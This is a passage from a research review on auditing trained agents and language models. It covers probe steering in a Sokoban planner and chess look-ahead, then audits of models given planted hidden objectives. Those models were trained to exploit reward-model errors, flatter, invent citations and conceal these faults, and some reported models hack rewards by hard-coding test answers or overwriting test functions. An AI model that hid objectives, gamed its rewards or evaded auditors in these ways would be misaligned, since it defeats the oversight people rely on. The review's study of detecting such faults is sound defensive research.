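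The comparison of plan quality provides less evidence. The F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at matched times outside them. But plans were worse at the start of a cycle (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve. Comparing plans that started at the same quality would remove this problem.

### Steering with the probes, and with random directions

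To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They repeated this as the agent moved and counted a success only if it solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

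As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors, scaled to about the same length as the probe's vectors so that both disturbed the network by a similar amount. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five probes or five sets of random vectors.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
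| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

In the first layer, random vectors achieved 31.5% for boxes, so only about 25 points of the 56.2% can be due to what the probe found. In the third layer, random vectors almost never redirected a box, so nearly all of the 80.6% remains. The agent never takes the long route by itself, so without the random vectors an auditor might have compared the results with zero and read the 56.2% as control over more than half the levels. The right baseline differs between the two layers, and nobody could have guessed either value in advance.

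Random vectors probably work as often as they do because each level has only two routes. Any strong disturbance along the short route may make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long one. Consistent with this, steering worked less well when Bush and colleagues did not intervene on the short route, especially when they were steering the agent's own path.

Success rates varied widely across the five sets of random vectors. Their mean of 33.7% and standard deviation of 32.7 percentage points are possible only if at least one rate was about 59% or higher. An auditor who had tried only one set could have concluded either that random steering does nothing or that it works in most levels. Even five sets are few, because the rank test described for untrained networks cannot give a p-value below $1/6$ with five random draws.

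Bush and colleagues then tried to improve the agent's play. Without time to think, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor it must not block. Adding the right piece of the plan let it solve many. The control again changed the interpretation, because edits to the box's path in the second layer did no better than random vectors, although edits to the agent's own path there were highly successful.

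### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the network's 96 channels one at a time, without using probes. In many of them, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box from there in a certain direction, such as down. Other channels do the same for the agent's own moves or combine several directions. They classed 59 channels as path channels. The other 37 include eight that pass on the next action and 21 without a clear meaning.

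To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from previous steps and let the network recompute the activations from the current picture. This removes memory without forcing the channels to values far from those in normal play.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
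| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4 |

The last row rules out the objection that erasing 59 channels does more damage than erasing 37 because it removes more. The experiment identifies the channels that carry the agent's plans from one step to the next. It does not show that the other channels are unimportant, and the agent could not play without them. The network can rebuild the next action from the rest of its activations at every step, so erasing the old value does little damage.

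The researchers also worked out how the network extends a path. The connections between channels are kernels, which are grids of weights three squares wide. In some kernels, an activation for "push right" at one square raises the activation for "push right" at the next square along, so each application extends the path by one square. Other kernels extend paths backward from a target, and weaker ones extend them around corners. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and weaken it, so that another route can replace it. Where two routes are possible for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

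This account makes predictions that the researchers could test:

- If negative activations at walls make the agent abandon bad routes, changing their sign should keep those routes alive. It did so in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and in 48.9% for short-term ones.
- If competing routes suppress each other through certain kernels, removing those kernels should leave both routes active, which is what happened in a level built for the purpose.
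- On boards much larger than those in training, the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve one kind of maze at up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed at 16 by 16. A factor of 1.4 could trap the plan in a loop.

The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different seeds, so the finding isn't peculiar to one training run, though how many seeds are enough depends on the claim. They labeled the channels in those networks automatically. On the original network, the automatic labels for the box and agent channels agreed with the manual ones at an F1 score of 73.7%, so the exact channel counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

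### Why 20.7% and 94.6% can both be right

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also changed channel activations during play and measured how often the agent's next action changed as intended. They compared the results with the scores of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
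| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The 20.7% is far below the 94.6% that Bush and colleagues report for steering the agent's path with a probe, but the two studies measured different things. Bush and colleagues used handmade levels with two routes, edited several squares repeatedly, and counted levels that the agent finished by the longer route. The 20.7% comes from the 2024 study, which tested single actions on standard hard levels and edited only the current square. It is also a best-case score, because the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leading to an obvious dead end. The average score was 7.1%. The networks also differed in their input and training time.

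The scores in the table are also not strictly comparable. The probe scores come from hard levels, whereas the later study mostly used medium ones. The agent-movement scores are probably low partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the steps when it was. The near-perfect scores in the first row are the least informative about planning, since those channels sit just before the output and hold only the next move.

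The table does support the claim that reading individual channels gives better control than the probes did. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say this is because the probes also put weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not drive it.

### How an intervention can mislead

Bush and colleagues found that steering worked best at a moderate strength. When the edits were strong, applying them to more squares made steering work less well. Strong edits can push activations outside the range of normal play, so a failed edit at high strength doesn't show that the plan is unused.

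Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried to keep their edits small. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they moved the activations $h$ just far enough for the probe's output to reach a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's list of weights. If the probe already gives more than $\alpha$, nothing changes. They needed this method to see any effect on hard levels. Even so, the neighbouring squares still held the old plan, and the researchers suspect that this contradiction caused some of the failures.

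Ablating one part of a network can hide that part's real effect if another part compensates. A DRC layer carries two sets of activations from step to step, a cell state and a hidden state, which hold similar information. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues replaced the stored cell state with its average, the network's performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Bush and colleagues had decoded and steered the plan in the cell state, so an auditor who ablated only the cell state might have reported that the plan contributes little. Individual channels are partly redundant too, since six of them represent pushing a box down.

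An agent can also compensate for an edit over time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. A brief edit may therefore change the next few moves without changing the final score.

Another error, the subspace illusion, creates an effect that normal play does not have. Imagine a layer with two units. Unit A is −1 when the agent is about to go left and +1 when it is about to go right, but no later layer reads it. Unit B is always 0 in normal play, and the agent would go right if B rose above 0. (Something else makes it go right in normal play.) An auditor studies the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. This direction separates left from right perfectly, because A does. The auditor now takes a run in which the agent goes left, with activations $(-1, 0)$, and copies in the component along $v$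 from a run in which it goes right, with activations $(1, 0)$:

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

Unit B is now 1, so the agent goes right. The auditor has used $v$ to both decode and change the decision, yet the agent never uses $v$ to decide. Testing random directions would not reveal the error, because few of them would both track the decision and disturb B in the right way. The auditor could catch it by copying both units in full, because B would then stay at 0 and the agent would still go left.

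The Sokoban probes could have had this fault, but the channel study makes that much less likely, because the researchers traced which kernels write to the path channels and which read from them. Tests supported the predictions they derived from those kernels.

### What "planning" means in these studies

Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their probes and interventions provide quantitative evidence that the agent forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. Their evidence that it evaluates plans comes mostly from examples in which it drops a route that would have blocked a corridor.

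Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several possible plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. A probe failed to find a value for each plan, and the benefit of waiting did not track the number of positions a standard search algorithm examines. They also found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or has a way to choose between them.

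The later channel study found both that competing routes are active at the same time and that one suppresses the other. The failed probe was therefore weak evidence that these effects were absent, as the researchers' own low confidence implied.

The way the DRC chooses routes still does not quite fit the definition of search. In one test, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of its target. The network chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they connect first, and it does not seem to compare their lengths. The whole process could be described as signals spreading across a grid until they connect a box to a target, and whether one calls this pathfinding or planning does not change the moves one would predict.

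Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation. This description depends on treating the path activations as a kind of value estimate, but they list ways in which the activations differ from one, including that they ignore the penalty for each step. The evidence that the agent has a plan that drives its moves does not depend on calling it a mesa-optimiser.

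The result is also easier to obtain in Sokoban than it would be in most environments, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and a small filter reaches just as far as a box moves in one push. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a DRC with one layer, in one with nine layers and no repeated ticks, and in a conventional network without memory. Their results for a simplified Pac-Man are preliminary. In the nine-layer agent, probe accuracy was again misleading. Probes read the box plan slightly better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but steering worked much better in the sixth. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

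Even for this network, the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving its starting position by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is evidence of a similar ability in a much larger network with a different design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the search it normally runs with. This network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

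The researchers used activation patching, which replaces some activations from one run of a network with those from another. They made a second version of each chess puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece, and ran the network on both. They then copied one square's activations from the altered puzzle into the original run. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the square's original activations held information needed for that choice.

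A large change would affect almost everything, including simple pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a weaker version of the network. They expected these changes to isolate what Leela computes beyond simple heuristics.

Leela's second move is the third in the sequence, counting both players' moves. In the tenth layer, patching the square where that move ends reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The baseline was the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55. This baseline is strict because the largest of 61 effects tends to be high by chance alone. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

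These results apply to 22,500 puzzles, which the researchers selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker network did not. The effects were stronger in puzzles where both players' first moves end on the same square, typically because Leela sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though probes for that move had low accuracy. The importance of future squares varied greatly between types of puzzle, and an attention unit that mattered most in one type mattered less in the others.

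Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to find the top-ranked move at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Some of these cases could be luck, since there are many layers and only one has to be right. But when they repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 such positions, they found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. In 63.4% of the positions, the right move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

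The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, but the winning moves were often sacrifices. Steering the network away from safe moves recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An auditor who predicted that Leela would play the winning line found in its middle layers would have been wrong in all 8,648 positions.

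## Audits of agents with planted faults and hidden objectives

Nobody has a known correct explanation of the Sokoban and chess networks to check findings against, so confidence in those findings comes from several methods agreeing. Researchers can also test auditing methods by training a model with a fault they choose, giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and scoring the auditors' reports. With enough models, the scores show how often a method finds the planted fault. Most of this work has used language models, though some has used agents that play games or control machines.

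### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Models like this learn partly from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on made-up articles and papers claiming that reward models really make these errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

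The model also began to exploit the other five errors, though it had never been rewarded for doing so, and new errors that it read about in a news article in the prompt. To check whether it had only become more suggestible, the researchers also tried articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. The effect was stronger when the articles attributed them to reward models. They concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour. This kind of check is needed even when the fault was planted deliberately. The researchers also trained the model not to admit the objective.

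Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table gives the person-hours each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | Route | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on text about reward-model errors | 1.5 |
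| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then related features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that drew out keywords, then searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never found it | Over 70 |

Access to the training data probably explains the difference in results. About 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the data were the made-up documents, and anyone who found one could easily find the rest. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only sent the model prompts, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data, although the people also differed, since Team 4 consisted of outside researchers. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could in principle have succeeded, since the model would describe the errors if asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered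 them.

Team 1's time of 1.5 hours doesn't show how long auditors with sparse autoencoders usually take, because the team was defined after its only member had succeeded. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with access to the tool, but split it in two after a member in New York found the documents before most of the others, in California, were awake. Team 2 had the same tool and needed three times as many hours as Team 3 did without it.

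*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the game, reports that Team 1 found the feature with a prompt about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours. The researchers later found that a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, returned the same training documents from the same prompt. Team 1's success therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder had extracted something the model was hiding.

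In another case the autoencoder did better. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for that recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while it wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Turning those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which is evidence that the model used them. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test, and it is unclear whether a blinded auditor would have thought to try it.

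### Automated auditors and 56 models

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, and testing one model with one fault gives little evidence about which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and an automated auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

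The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. This tool had the target continue fragments of text outside the usual conversation format, and a helper model wrote a varied set of fragments. Without the helper, the tool did no better than chat.

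Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped only with some targets. For models trained on documents with the milder concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false admissions.

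Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce accurate clues when tested by itself and still not help an auditor. One of the three reasons they suggest is that auditors may hardly use the tool. Auditors never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another is that a noisy tool may draw auditors away from a method that works. When the auditor had conversation summaries from Petri, another automated tool, its success rate fell to 30.9%. After reading the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone.

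The last reason is that an auditor can have the right clue and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One target had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder would have counted as a success if it had been scored on the relevance of its features.

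The headline percentages measure only detection. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an auditor who made ten guesses was not penalised if nine were wrong. Judging how far to trust an audit that reports a fault also requires the false alarm rate on sound models. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor finds 6 of them but also reports a fault in 18 of the 90 sound models. The detection rate is 60%, but only 6 of the 24 reports, or 25%, are correct.

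### When better prompting looks like insight into a network

Suppose an auditor predicts a model's decisions with 75% accuracy from conversation, and with 82% after also seeing its activations. That gain may overstate the value of reading the activations, because the auditor could have reached 82% without them if a better question would have led the model to explain its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues) calls this the elicitation confounder.

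To control for it, they decided in advance how each model would explain its answers. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its price and colour, and answers whether to buy it. The tree uses between one and four of these facts. A third of the models were trained to explain their true rule, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to give explanations.

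The auditor, again a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some conditions it also received either the model's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
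|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| None, using a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, the most useful tool was relevance patching, a gradient-related method that scores how much each input contributes to the decision. Neither the autoencoder features nor two other popular kinds of tool reliably helped.

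The last row gives the score of an ordinary program that generates decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten decisions and combines their predictions by vote. The program uses no information from inside the model, yet with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. It has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree. Even so, its score suggests that the language-model auditor made poor use of the ten decisions, and that part of the auditor's gain from the tool came from information it could have worked out from those decisions.

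Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add, but it applies to an ideal auditor. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Then

$$\text{best accuracy with } W - \text{best accuracy without } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond everything else the auditor has. If $W$ adds no information, an ideal auditor gains nothing from it. A real auditor can still gain, because the tool may spell out something it had failed to infer. A fair baseline therefore needs the best available analysis of the black-box data, as well as good prompts.

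For models without explanation training, relevance patching was better than the program at identifying the facts that a model's rule used. Its F1 score was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the auditor with no tool. Knowing the right facts helped less with predictions because the auditor also needed the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the model does not buy. For rules that used four facts, every method's prediction accuracy was close to 60%, not far above guessing.

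They also examined what the tools' scores depended on. After accounting for which fact was being scored and its value, whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 55.5% of the variance in relevance patching scores. For the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, that figure was 2.3%, while which fact was being scored explained 46.8%. The logit lens's output therefore mostly described the question the model had received and gave little information about how the model answered it.

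### A probe that did no better than reading the answer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. In an experiment published in July 2026, a researcher planted such a flaw while training a small language model to do arithmetic. The grading program also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 9 − 4 it would accept both 5 and 13.

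At first the model never found the flaw. The researcher then made the problems longer, printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, and included an example that copied the hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished cheating answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The same probe scored 0.54 with shuffled labels, so it had detected a real difference between the two. But simply checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model started to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe scored 0.565, barely above chance.

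The researcher then tried to produce a better-disguised cheat by requiring the model to show its working, but the model stopped cheating and its accuracy rose to 91%. This was one small model with a single seed per experiment. The result still illustrates how hard it is to test a probe on subtle cheating, where it would matter, because the only cheat that training produced was obvious in the text.

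Reading the output is also a strong baseline in more realistic tasks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave language models programming problems and the chance to cheat, for example by editing the test files. A language model that judged the results was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

### Wordle agents that would not cheat

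An attempt to plant a fault can also fail. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes an attempt to train agents to cheat at Wordle, the word-guessing game. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The author first rewarded both kinds of tile, then made the reward easier to exploit by giving more for yellow tiles than for green ones and adding up the reward over all turns. An agent could then get more reward by prolonging the game than by solving it.

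None of the seven training runs ended with a cheating agent. In the sixth, the agent began to draw out its games to an average of six turns, but the average was back to 3.75 by the end of training. The seventh run removed a penalty that kept the agent close to its starting policy, but that didn't help either. The author finally made cheating agents by training them to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

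One of these agents met the author's criterion for cheating because its true score, which rewards fast solutions, had fallen by 0.051. The agent's weights had not been saved, so the author had to train it again. Two new agents trained with the same recipe differed from the baseline by −0.002 and +0.002 on the same secret words. The author withdrew the original result, which had been due to chance.

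The author also gave up a broader claim. The aim was to detect cheating from games that an older, honest policy had already played. Each old game gets a weight $w$, which is the probability that the new policy would have made the same guesses divided by the probability that the old policy would. The share of the $n$ old games that still carry useful information about the new policy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

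This share was 0.00 for the three cheating agents tested and 0.64 for a harmless variant of the old policy, so the author took a value below 0.05 as a sign of cheating. Two more agents contradicted this. One had become much better at Wordle and scored 0.03, while another had simply become worse and scored 0.12. The measure detects how far a policy has moved from the old one, whether or not it cheats. When the author compared a cheating agent with a harmless one at a similar distance, none of six diagnostics met the author's preset criterion for detecting cheating.

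The current proposal is to count how often an agent makes guesses that the old policy would almost never make. Such guesses made up 15% to 16% of the cheating agents' guesses and at most 5% of the harmless agents' guesses. But all the cheating agents had imitated versions of the same scripted player, so the measure may only detect that player's word preferences.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly on its programming problems unless explicitly told to look for ways to cheat. In another programming environment, a larger Qwen model learned without such instructions to overwrite the function that tested its answers, within about 100 training steps in every observed run. Whether researchers can study a fault that arose in training, or must plant one themselves, depends partly on the model and on how easily it finds the exploit by chance.

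### Broken agents in games and control tasks

Some earlier studies gave people flawed game-playing agents to diagnose. In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio trained Frogger agents with deliberate flaws and asked participants to identify what each agent could and couldn't do from visual summaries of its play. In 2021, Olson and colleagues used a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. When they showed non-experts counterfactual states (game images altered so that the agent would act differently), the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

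Amitai and colleagues tested ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people request clips of particular behaviour by an agent. People who instead watched a fixed selection of clips started with more correct hypotheses about the agent, and ASQ-IT users did better only after they had checked their hypotheses.

These studies each tested one or two kinds of explanation, so they cannot show which of the many available methods is most useful. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a direct comparison called EvalXRL. A language model receives a broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, and has to repair the agent. Its score is

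$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $P$ is how well the agent performs. If the sound agent scores 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 0.75.

One planned environment is a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that cost 5. A planted malfunction sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$ to the agent, while a small one one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent goes for small treasures. In other malfunctions, a temperature sensor in a data centre's cooling system reads 5°C too high, and a traffic-light controller faces rush hour after training only on quiet periods.

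The design has two controls. In the first, the language model has to repair the agent without any explanation method. This control is essential because the language model can read the source code and might immediately notice a discount factor of 0.3, leaving nothing for an explanation method to add. In the example, if the language model reaches 0.60 without the method, the method deserves credit for only 0.15 of the 0.75. In the second control, the language model receives a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair once the diagnosis is known.

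Rachum and colleagues predict that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true but irrelevant symptom. They plan to report negative scores without rounding them up to zero, which would make a harmful method look merely useless. The paper, from August 2026, presents the design and hypotheses but no results. They planned to run the pilot next, and its results do not seem to have appeared by early December.

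### Answer keys that are wrong or already known

Researchers can test an automated auditor without planting a fault, by asking it to reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an auditor based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the parts of a language model that earlier researchers had linked to a task, and it ran experiments to work out what each part did. Across six tasks, its explanations often agreed with the published ones. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments agreed about as often.

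Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One paper described an attention head, a unit that moves information between words, as a "previous-token head", which attends to the word just before the current one. The auditor's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, the preceding word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An auditor that reported this correctly would have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper.

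Claude, the auditor, may also have known some of the answers already. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could list the relevant attention heads and their published roles without running any experiments. During the audit, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations still contained mistakes, so neither its behaviour nor its score revealed this prior knowledge.

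To test whether Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed random noise into the results. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. If Claude had only recalled the published answer, the noise would have made no difference. But the stable accuracy at lower noise levels could mean either that Claude used its memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

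As an alternative that needs no answer key, Haklay and colleagues tested whether heads the auditor had grouped together were interchangeable. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the network's output. On this test, the published groupings scored better than random ones, and the auditor's usually scored between the two. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the auditor has correctly described what they do.

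Planting faults avoids relying on doubtful reference explanations, and newly created faults can't be in a language model's training data. But that data probably includes descriptions of many common types of reinforcement learning bugs, so Rachum and colleagues also propose faults that combine several problems in new ways.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one. In Anthropic's game, a small set of documents stated the cause of the model's behaviour outright, which real training data may never do. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely.

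In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A detection rate for one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for another, let alone for natural faults. Planting faults by several methods, as this study did, at least shows which tools' success depends on a particular method.

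A planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. Anthropic's model and the 56 models in AuditBench were trained to conceal their faults, and a model with a natural fault might not have had such training. Marks and colleagues list this among the ways their game may be unrealistic.

Zhong and colleagues defend simple planted rules by arguing that a tool that fails in an easy case is unlikely to succeed in a hard one. This is reasonable as long as the case is easy for the tool in question, which is less certain for sparse autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues applied autoencoders released for the Gemma 2 models to copies of those models that had since learned a new rule. An autoencoder may have no feature for something the network learned after the autoencoder was made, and might do better on a fault that was already there. The argument also applies only to negative results, so the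 success of relevance patching on decision trees is little evidence that it would find a natural fault.

Another reply is to let the fault develop as it plausibly would in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model acquires its fault roughly as a real model would, the two should represent it in roughly the same way. This is more an expectation than a finding, and the Wordle experiment shows that such training may not produce the fault at all.

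Game-playing agents make this advice easier to follow, because the CoinRun agents that ignore the coin acquired that fault in ordinary training. Researchers could train other agents with more varied coin positions, confirm how each agent behaves on levels that the auditors never see, and then give the auditors both kinds without saying which is which. They could then measure how often auditors report faults in the sound agents, a false alarm rate that AuditBench's success rates leave out.

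## Checks that catch these errors, and what each costs

The checks have to be routine, because a silent failure gives an auditor no reason to look for it. Testing the harness should come first, since a fault there makes every later result unreliable, and the test takes minutes while retraining agents takes days.

The table gives rough estimates of the time each check would take for one example claim, that a CoinRun agent "tracks the distance to the nearest enemy". The estimates assume that training one agent takes a day on one graphics processor, and that playing and recording 1,000 levels takes ten minutes.

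| Check | Error it catches | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and what would refute it | Fitting the claim to the results | A precise claim about the wrong quantity | An hour or two |
| Test the harness | Interventions that never run, runs that don't repeat | Errors that repeat exactly, such as always reading the wrong unit | Under an hour |
| Run a positive and a negative control | A method that can't find the signal, or finds it everywhere | Signals fainter than the one in the positive control | Two days |
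| Choose the null | Results that chance, elapsed time or the picture explains | Explanations that nobody thought of | Half a day |
| Intervene | Information that the agent holds but doesn't use | Backup routes, effects of unnatural activations | Half a day |
| Repeat on other seeds | Quirks of one training run | Choices that all the runs share | Five days for five seeds |
| Have someone else rerun it | Missing files, unstated choices | Errors in code that both auditors use | A few hours, or days to rewrite the code |

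### The claim in writing

"Tracks" could mean that the distance is decodable, used or necessary. The auditor takes it to mean that, in levels the agent has never seen, a linear probe on the last hidden layer predicts the distance to the nearest enemy, and the agent uses that information to time its jumps. Any of three results would refute this claim: the probe does no better than on untrained networks, its predictions don't follow the nearest enemy when there are several, or editing the distance signal moves the jumps no more than random edits do. Testing the second requires levels with two or three enemies at independent distances, because a lone enemy is always the nearest.

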